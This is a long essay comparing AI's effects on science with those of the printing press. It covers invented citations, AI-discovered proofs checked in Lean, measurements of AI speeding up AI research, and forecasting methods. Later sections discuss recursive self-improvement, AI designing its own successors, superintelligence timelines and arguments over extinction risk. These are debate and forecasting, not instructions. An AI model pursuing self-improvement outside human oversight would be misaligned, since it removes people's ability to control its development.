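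Language models can cite papers that do not exist, complete with plausible authors and titles, and these invented citations do more harm once they are published. arXiv has introduced one-year bans to deter careless use of AI. ChatAI's article on the bans describes a study in The Lancet that found invented citations in papers that had passed peer review. The study's lead author, Maxim Topaz, warned that doctors and the people who write medical guidelines might rely on evidence that doesn't exist.

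Anyone can catch an invented citation by looking the paper up, but reviewers still missed some, so they are likely to miss subtler mistakes more often. A reader cannot tell from the reference list whether an author invented a citation on purpose or copied it from a chatbot without checking it.

Scientists were publishing many mistakes before chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor report that misuse of older machine-learning methods led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19 found that none had produced a tool doctors could use. A 2016 study found that about one in five genetics papers contained errors because Excel had turned the names of some genes into dates, such as Septin 2 into 2 September.

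Narayanan and Kapoor write that errors in science often persist for years because scientists have little to gain from correcting them. Few people lose anything when a flawed paper stays in print, whereas a software company loses customers if its program crashes. Scientists who want to check a paper often cannot. Among 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code, 93 percent of the authors did not.

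A forecast has to account for errors because correcting them may not speed up as much as writing papers. If a field publishes 100 flawed papers a year and each takes three years to correct, about 300 are uncorrected at any time. If AI doubles the number of flawed papers published each year and corrections take just as long, that total rises to 600. To return to 300, the field would have to correct each paper within eighteen months. AI could also speed up correction, since a program can check references or rerun an analysis much faster than a volunteer can.

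### Misprints and AI errors

A printer could correct a misprint for every owner of a book with one errata list. But two scientists who ask a chatbot the same question may get different wrong answers, so no single list could correct them all.

In this respect chatbots are more like scribes than printers. A scientist can check them much as readers once compared manuscripts, by asking several models the same question and looking for disagreements. If three models each get one question in ten wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on only one question in a thousand.

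But models may share mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same text. If the three models had all learned the same false claims, they would give the same wrong answer to one question in ten, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Comparing their answers would not reveal these errors, just as comparing two copies of one printed table does not reveal errors in the table.

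The best evidence so far on how much the models' errors overlap is indirect. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists judged hypotheses related to their own published papers, including some that AI had proposed. Models that answer straight away tended to suggest similar ideas to one another, while those that reason first suggested more varied ones. Models with similar ideas may well make similar mistakes too, but the study compared hypotheses, not factual errors. Asking three models is therefore probably safer than asking one, but not nearly as safe as the one-in-a-thousand figure implies.

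AI companies can replace a faulty model for all its users at once, whereas printers had to rely on buyers to find the errata list and correct their own copies. But a new model doesn't correct the answers that people have already copied into their work. If an invented reference from a single conversation gets into a published paper, every reader sees it, and later authors may copy it without ever having used a chatbot.

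## When the technology does the research itself

A press could print hundreds of copies of Kepler's planetary tables, but Kepler had to calculate them first. AI systems can now do some of the research as well as the copying. During 2026 they solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and the companies that make them increasingly used them to develop their successors. Printing presses had no such role in designing better presses.

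### Large models as a cultural technology

Some scholars think AI belongs in the same class as print anyway. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that a large model lets people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries do. Companies train the model on enormous amounts of human writing, which produces an incomplete summary that users can query, rearrange and restyle. The article compares this summary with a market price, which condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail.

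On this view, discovery requires acting on the world, forming new ideas about how it works, revising them when the evidence changes and setting new goals. People can do these things, but a cultural technology only passes on what they find. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four co-authors, was blunter on his website, where he called language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

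Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day have the missing abilities, since human brains have them. But in 2025 they thought that all artificial systems were still very far from this, and that training larger models would not help. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

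The article also includes two expectations about science that were tested in 2026. The first is that models should be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. The second is that they might find connections between distant fields that no single person had noticed. An open mathematical problem tests both expectations because nobody has written down the answer, but pieces of it may be scattered across the literature.

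### From finding papers to finding proofs

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that other people had already published (Live in the Future, 2026). Finding them was useful, and it is what one would expect from a form of information retrieval.

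Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made about eighty years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. This time nobody had published the answer, and Bloom signed a companion paper that endorsed the result. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the result for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

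The proof used known tools from a distant field. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Another mathematician, Melanie Matchett Wood, thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The proof supports Farrell and colleagues' suggestion that models might connect distant fields. Eisenstein had expected much the same of scholars with a shelf of printed books, but those scholars had to make the connections themselves.

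At the start of August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. It said each had cost less than $2,000, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many attempts had failed. On 8 September it announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) adds that the AI solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies it tried more than 3,700.

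### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One result from later that month shows both how much AI can now discover and how little a discovery may change in practice. It concerns a problem that computer scientists call 3-SAT. For example, a host has 20 possible guests and a set of rules, each listing three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "Anna comes, or Ben stays away, or Clara comes". The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies every rule. Trying every list would work, but there are about a million of them, and each extra guest doubles the number. Cleverer methods had already reduced the growth in work for each extra guest from a factor of 2 to about 1.3.

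In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi suggested a limit to such improvements. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some number c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the hardest cases with n guests. Each extra guest would then multiply the work by at least 2^c, which is more than 1.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its AI that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the proof gives a method whose number of steps is roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n). Dividing that exponent by n gives log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average factor for each guest therefore falls towards 1, and no fixed c can hold.

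The factor falls extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constants the formula leaves out, it is still about 1.58 for 2^100 guests, which is worse than the older methods, and about 1.10 for 2^10,000 guests. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the paper's better version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the software engineers already use.

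The refutation still matters a great deal to theorists. They had shown that many other problems were hard if the hypothesis was true, and those results have now lost their support. The refutation counts as knowledge growth in the strictest of the four senses, but it may never affect anything outside the field.

Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. According to a label on the paper's web page, humans understand "some parts" of it.

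### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Both companies had checked their proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Until recently, translating a major proof into a form that a computer could check was an enormous job. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes several such projects, all of which needed teams of people to fill in details. One project checked Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and his team finished the computer check in 2014.

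AI has cut that wait from sixteen years to almost nothing for some results. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a completed Lean check, which made mathematicians confident that it was correct. Two days after OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as "toast".

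Quick checks matter more when there are many proofs. If one expert took two weeks to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take about 28 years. Some still need expert checking, because not all came with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

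A checker also makes an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose one in 200 of a model's attempts at a theorem is correct. A mathematician might have to read a couple of hundred wrong proofs to find a right one. If a program can reject the wrong ones, the company can let the model try 1,000 times, and the chance of at least one success is over 99 percent, provided the attempts are independent. Farrell and colleagues argued that models keep making things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity, but in mathematics a separate program can test whether a proof is correct.

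Lean also has limits. It confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the statement was right, although its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's. Some steps that look obvious to people are also very hard to express in Lean. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) to explain why OpenAI had no Lean proof of one of its October results. OpenAI released a Lean proof of that result between his first draft and publication, and he added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

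Understanding takes longer. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student checking every step of a new proof, then having no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that put simplicity ahead of the best bound. A month later, Cook reported another simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). OpenAI has also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the original proof.

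A mathematician can now be sure that a theorem is true without having any idea why. Reinhold, by contrast, understood Copernicus's mathematics but did not believe his theory.

### Is this still a cultural technology?

Part of the cultural-technology view still holds after these results. People chose most of the problems, and human writing supplied the techniques. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute about credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his dealings with OpenAI and his progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. OpenAI says it began its effort on 1 September, only a week before the announcement. The dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the big AI companies' tools on unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed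 by credit controversy* (2026).

But "information retrieval" is a poor description of producing a proof that nobody had written before. A defender of the view could reply that the models only recombine existing ideas, which may be true, but human mathematicians mostly do the same. If recombining ideas counts as passing on information, the view no longer distinguishes a technology that spreads discoveries from the people who make them.

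A better defence is that AI has yet to invent a really new technique. Fortnow believes that the most famous open problem in his field, P versus NP, will need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He may be right, but such predictions, including his own, have a poor record. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and admits he failed to imagine it would be finding proofs itself in less than five years.

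### When the answer has to come from a laboratory

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 hours in total across the agents, equal to ten years of full-time work for one person. But in early October the system's function was still unknown, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026).

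The history of CRISPR suggests how long the next step can take. Researchers in Osaka described its odd repeating DNA in 1987. Experiments did not show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and it became a gene-editing tool in 2012. Biologists now have much better equipment and know what kind of function to look for, so they may be far quicker with Claude's system, but they will still have to grow cells and observe the results.

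The enzyme system also caused a dispute about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026). If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents contributed less to the discovery than it first appeared.

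Medicine is slower still. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI. On 9 September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that regulators normally require. The company calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Doctors have to follow patients long enough to see whether their lungs get worse, just as Tycho had to wait for Saturn to move. Similar delays help explain why many scientists' backlogs of untested hypotheses are growing.

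### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells or patients, but they use a lot of expensive computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the possible end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. It adds that "we are not there yet".

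Three reports from late 2026 give some idea of how close companies are to having AI do the research itself. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported on themselves.

| Company | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How fast its models' scores on an index of benchmarks are rising | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March |
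| Google DeepMind | How fast its models' scores on its own index are rising | No significant speed-up |

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the increase, so without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one.

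Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, so a doubled score does not imply doubled progress on messier work.

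Outsiders cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. There is some reason to trust METR's account. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97.

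Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

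Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. With the same computing power, researchers then have to work four times as fast to double the rate at which they find better methods, and nine times as fast to triple it. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's figure depends on rough assumptions and the staff's on impressions of their own work. If Cotra is roughly right, researchers are working ten times as fast but have only doubled the pace of progress.

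OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something much narrower, estimating how many of the tasks that researchers handed to agents were completed without help. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. An average of such different rates can rise even if the agents don't improve. With equal numbers of the two tasks, the average would be 52 percent. If researchers learned to hand over four monitoring jobs for every coding job, it would rise to 68 percent. The doubling since March probably reflects better agents as well, but the figure alone can't show how much of it they explain, or how long people spent finding and fixing the failures. The agents are also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*,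 reports that some used $23,000.

Google DeepMind's finding contrasts most directly with METR's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company's index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Either the situation had changed quickly or he was using the term more loosely than Anthropic does.

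Some of the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may come from their use of different indices, but one company could also be making better use of its models. Either way, forecasters should hesitate to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry, let alone to all of science. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

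### Two forecasts from the same day

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, two groups of researchers published very different forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) moved its forecasts much earlier. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The contributors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

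Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. This matters so much to them because faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Cotra calculates that, on a simple extrapolation of this kind, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

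The two groups therefore disagree about whether rapid progress in AI research will carry over to everything else. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe. AI did best in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and METR's estimate mainly concerns tasks of the same kind. But the gap may not last. Fortnow's doubts about Lean were out of date before he published them, and AI that did better research might find ways to learn open-ended tasks too. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast by more than a year largely because of one company's results, and most of the evidence for those results is still secret.

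Both groups could also be right, because one is mainly predicting what AI will be able to do and the other how soon the world will change as a result. Even if AI overtakes the best AI researchers at the end of 2027, patients with scarred lungs will probably still have to wait another two or three years for rentosertib.

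## Turning the print record into a forecast

A forecaster who relies only on the printing press is like a family that estimates how long its new kitchen will take by asking one neighbour how long theirs took. If the two kitchens are much alike, the chance that the new one will take longer is one in two. If the family asked ten neighbours with similar kitchens, each of the eleven kitchens would be equally likely to be the slowest, so the chance that the new one would take longer than all the others would be one in eleven. Even if AI is exactly the same kind of thing as the press, the forecaster can conclude from this one case only that AI is as likely to expand knowledge more slowly than the press did as it is to do so faster.

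Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, would call the comparison between the printing press and AI an analogy rather than reference class forecasting. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he reserves the latter term for comparisons with larger samples and closer resemblances, and complains that people use its good reputation to support much looser arguments.

People also chose the press as a precedent because of what followed it. Suppose ten societies adopt a new way of copying text. Three have a burst of new science, after 100, 150 and 200 years, and the other seven have none. A forecaster who knows only about those three will predict a burst after about 150 years, but the full record supports only a 30 percent chance of any burst.

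Adding more cases means choosing them, and the choice can determine the forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises in all the main accounts of probability, including those that don't define probability by counting past cases. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests about a 0 percent chance that AI will. But about a dozen times, an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a chance of about 100 percent. Alexander notes that users of the web forum LessWrong call arguing over such comparisons "reference class tennis".

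The choice of historical comparison also affects forecasts of pace. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) first treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across the economy, like electricity. Such technologies usually change societies very gradually. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, he thinks the closest parallels are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster therefore has to judge what AI will be able to do before choosing a historical comparison, and the AI Futures Project and its critics disagree about that judgment.

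### Electricity, computers and the internet

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and got an average of 41 years. They measured the time until a technology arrived in a country, which can be long before most people there use it.

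The table gives their lags beside the time each technology took to have a large effect on productivity, where economists have estimated it.

| Technology | Average years from invention to arrival in a country | Years to a large effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | – | About 60 in Britain, and 100 to the peak |
| Telegraph | 51 | – |
| Electricity | 49 | About 40 in the United States |
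| Personal computer | 14 | About 20 in the United States |
| Internet | 6 | – |
| 4G mobile networks | 2 | – |

Suppose a forecaster puts the press's adoption lag at 50 years and combines it with the lags for electricity, the personal computer and the internet. The median of the four is about 32 years. Adding 4G as a fifth case lowers the median to 14 years, while adding the telegraph instead raises it to 49. Either addition is easy to defend, since all of these technologies carry information or the power to run machines.

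Including writing would lengthen the forecast. Scribes in Mesopotamia were keeping accounts on clay by about 3200 BC, but the best-known Babylonian mathematical tablets date from about 1800 BC, some 1,400 years later. Few people would expect AI to take that long, but it is hard to justify a class of "external memory" that leaves out writing.

A forecaster could use the trend in the lags instead of their average. In Fink and colleagues' data, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. Their fitted line predicts a lag of about 8 years for a technology invented in 2022. But extending that line back to 1450 implies that the press would have taken about 4,700 years to reach the average country, so the trend, which describes the last two centuries, can't be extended to include the press.

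Some of the fall also comes from how the researchers built the data. They chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which leaves out those that failed to spread. Their records for 4G, which came into use in 2009, end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record was 14 years. The average leaves out countries that hadn't adopted it by then.

The productivity lags are closer to what forecasters want, but they depend just as much on starting dates. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's improved engine. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he counts about forty years for electricity from 1882, when Thomas Edison began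 supplying power in New York. The table's apparent pattern, in which lags fall from 60 to 40 to 20 years and would reach zero for AI, depends on when the computer's lag starts. If it starts with the first electronic machines of the 1940s, it is about 50 years and the pattern disappears.

For a forecast, the reasons electricity took so long to change factories are more useful than the number of years it took. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Many owners who bought electric motors used each one to turn a section of the old shaft. The large savings came only when every machine had its own motor. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a repair in one department no longer stopped all the others. By 1900, motors supplied less than 5 percent of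 the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) puts their share at about 78 percent in 1929.

Owners had waited because their old factories still worked. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Immigration then fell sharply because of the war and, later, new laws, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices. Manufacturing productivity, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The forty-year lag might have been a different length without the war and the immigration laws.

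David and Wright also worry that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown too long. Other scholars have included the waterwheel, lasers, mass production and chemical engineering. Some of these may be parts of a larger change, as Palmer argues of the personal computer and the internet. If so, a list that counts them separately has fewer independent cases than it seems to.

### If nobody foresaw the effects of print

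Tyler Cowen would question using the print record to forecast AI's effects. Cowen (2023) argues that no one foresaw what printing would bring, and that people can predict only the short-term effects of a radical technology, and those imperfectly. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about the longer term, which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He mainly argues against the prediction that AI will cause human extinction, which he calls a distant possibility, like every other future. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because great changes are coming anyway.

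Cowen is right that nobody in 1450 could have predicted details such as Lenin's pamphlets. But as early as 1468, Bishop Bussi saw the general direction correctly when he wrote that print brought books within reach of the poor. In a reply to Cowen, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that a thoughtful person in 1440 could have made very good general predictions, though he gives no examples from the time.

A forecast of pace also needs less detail than a forecast of events. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many will. The insurer has records of thousands of houses, though, while a forecaster of AI has only a handful of past inventions to go on. Cowen's argument is therefore strong against precise dates but weaker against claims such as "checking will slow medicine more than mathematics", because people can already observe the causes behind them.

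Alexander objects to the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what the aliens were going to do, and few people would find that comforting. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1 percent chance would not be reassuring either, because anyone could make a disaster look less likely by inventing more harmless scenarios.

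Cowen expects AI to do a great deal of harm but even more good, and he has paid for research on making it safe. He argues for going ahead because standing still is impossible. Mowshowitz accepts that change is coming but rejects that conclusion. He would refuse to board a plane that might not land, and if he had to fly eventually, he would work on a safer plane first. He also thinks past inventions are poor evidence about AI because they were tools, whereas AI could become more intelligent than the people using it. He believes most possible futures with such a system are bad for people, so more uncertainty is a reason for more worry.

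That last step needs its own argument, because uncertainty is no more a reason to think most futures are bad than to think they are good. Alexander proposes a probability of 50 percent for a statement you know nothing about, but this does not work for dates. Someone who has no idea when AI will double the pace of science can't give 50 percent each to the 2020s, the 2030s and all later decades, since the total would be 150 percent.

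Cowen himself does not seem fully agnostic about pace. *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) reports that at a conference that year he seemed to expect large gains from AI eventually, but later than most people in the industry do. That is a reasonable forecast.

Forecasters who don't know how fast a change will come should widen their range to include both earlier and later dates. Suppose someone thinks a major change in science is equally likely to come in 2, 20 or 200 years. The average is 74 years, but a government that planned for the change to come then would have a one in three chance of being 72 years late.

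### Which of print's delays carry over

One way to improve on a single average is to divide the path from invention to effect into stages and ask what slowed each one. If the cause is still present, the delay may be too.

| Stage | How long it took with print | Does that duration carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the tool | About 50 years to reach 205 cities | No for using AI, partly for building it |
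| Reproduction of old knowledge | 50 to 100 years | No, except for unwritten skills |
| Training of users | Over 300 years for a third of people to be able to read | No for individuals, partly for institutions |
| Checking | Minutes for a misprint, decades for planetary tables | Yes where nature sets the pace |
| New findings | 43 to 187 years after 1500, in astronomy | No, though acceptance may stay slow |
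| Economic effect | No clear effect on whole economies | Print offers no duration to carry over |

Early printers had to find equipment and training, but people who wanted to use AI already had computers and the internet. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, says that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Building the most advanced models is more like early printing, because it requires scarce chips, large amounts of electricity and data centres that take years to build.

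Reproducing old texts took decades because every copy required paper and labour and had to travel by cart or ship. AI companies have already trained their models on much of what people have published, and delivering one more answer costs very little. Unwritten skills are harder to pass on. Printers had no manual on making type until 1540, and a laboratory technician who can tell by eye that a cell culture is failing may never have written down how.

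Children take years to learn to read, and in 1500 few families could spare the time or pay a teacher. A scientist can question a chatbot in ordinary language on the first day, but institutions take longer to adapt. A laboratory that gives its staff chatbots but keeps the same benches, schedules and approval forms resembles the factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shaft. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also expects AI to require new ways of working, but thinks it will affect productivity sooner than steam and electricity did, because societies have become better at using new technologies.

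The time needed for checking varies more than that of any other stage. A proof checker can confirm a theorem almost at once, but AI couldn't have shortened the decades that Tycho and Kepler had to wait for Saturn to move along its orbit. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove such delays. Automated laboratories could help some fields by letting a program order an experiment as easily as it runs a calculation. Other fields have to wait for organisms to grow and regulators to decide. WIPO reports that a genetically modified crop takes an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to approval.

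After the printing press arrived, new findings took a long time to appear. That delay is the least likely to recur with AI, since AI systems have already found new proofs. The delay before people accept a finding may last longer. Students were still using Sacrobosco's textbook a century after Copernicus, partly because the people who chose the books had built their careers on the old astronomy. A professor's career is about as long now as it was then. But professors have less power to hold back a result in fields where anyone can test it quickly.

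Electricity is a better guide than print to AI's economic effect because economists can date when electricity's effect arrived. Science is also slow to reach industry. WIPO finds that, on average, ten years pass before a patent cites a scientific article, and the patented idea must still be turned into a product. Companies also put off replacing equipment that still works, which delayed electrification and could delay AI in factories and hospitals.

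Simply adding these delays together would overstate the total, because the stages overlap. When Copernicus published, most Europeans could not read, but the people who needed his book could. A forecaster who assumed that new science would begin only after the whole population had learned to read would have predicted it centuries too late.

### How much the slow stages hold back the rest

The stages of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 70 for reading, analysis and writing and 30 for experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast but leaves the experiments unchanged, the project takes 7 weeks plus 30, or 37, which is about 2.7 times as fast. If the desk work took no time, the project would still take 30 weeks, about 3.3 times as fast as before.

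If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*). The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *k* becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces the formula to the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show why each added processor speeds up a computer by less.

| Share of work AI speeds up (*f*) | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Limit |
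|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When *f* is 0.7, making AI ten times better at the desk work raises the speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.3. If AI stays the same and *f* rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the speed-up nearly doubles. Forecasters who focus on how capable models are becoming may therefore be giving too little attention to *f*.

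So far the measured gains are well below these limits. Scientists say they save seven hours a week, which would make their work about 1.2 times as fast. If *f* is 0.7, that would mean AI has made the desk work only a third faster.

The limit of 3.3 times holds only if the experiments take as long as before. If robots and better planning cut them from 30 weeks to 10, the whole project would take 17 weeks and be 5.9 times as fast. The new total is the sum of the stages, each shortened by its own speed-up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) considers maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for mental tasks and 25 times for physical ones, taken from optimistic scenarios in the literature. At those rates the project would take 1.9 weeks, about 53 times as fast.

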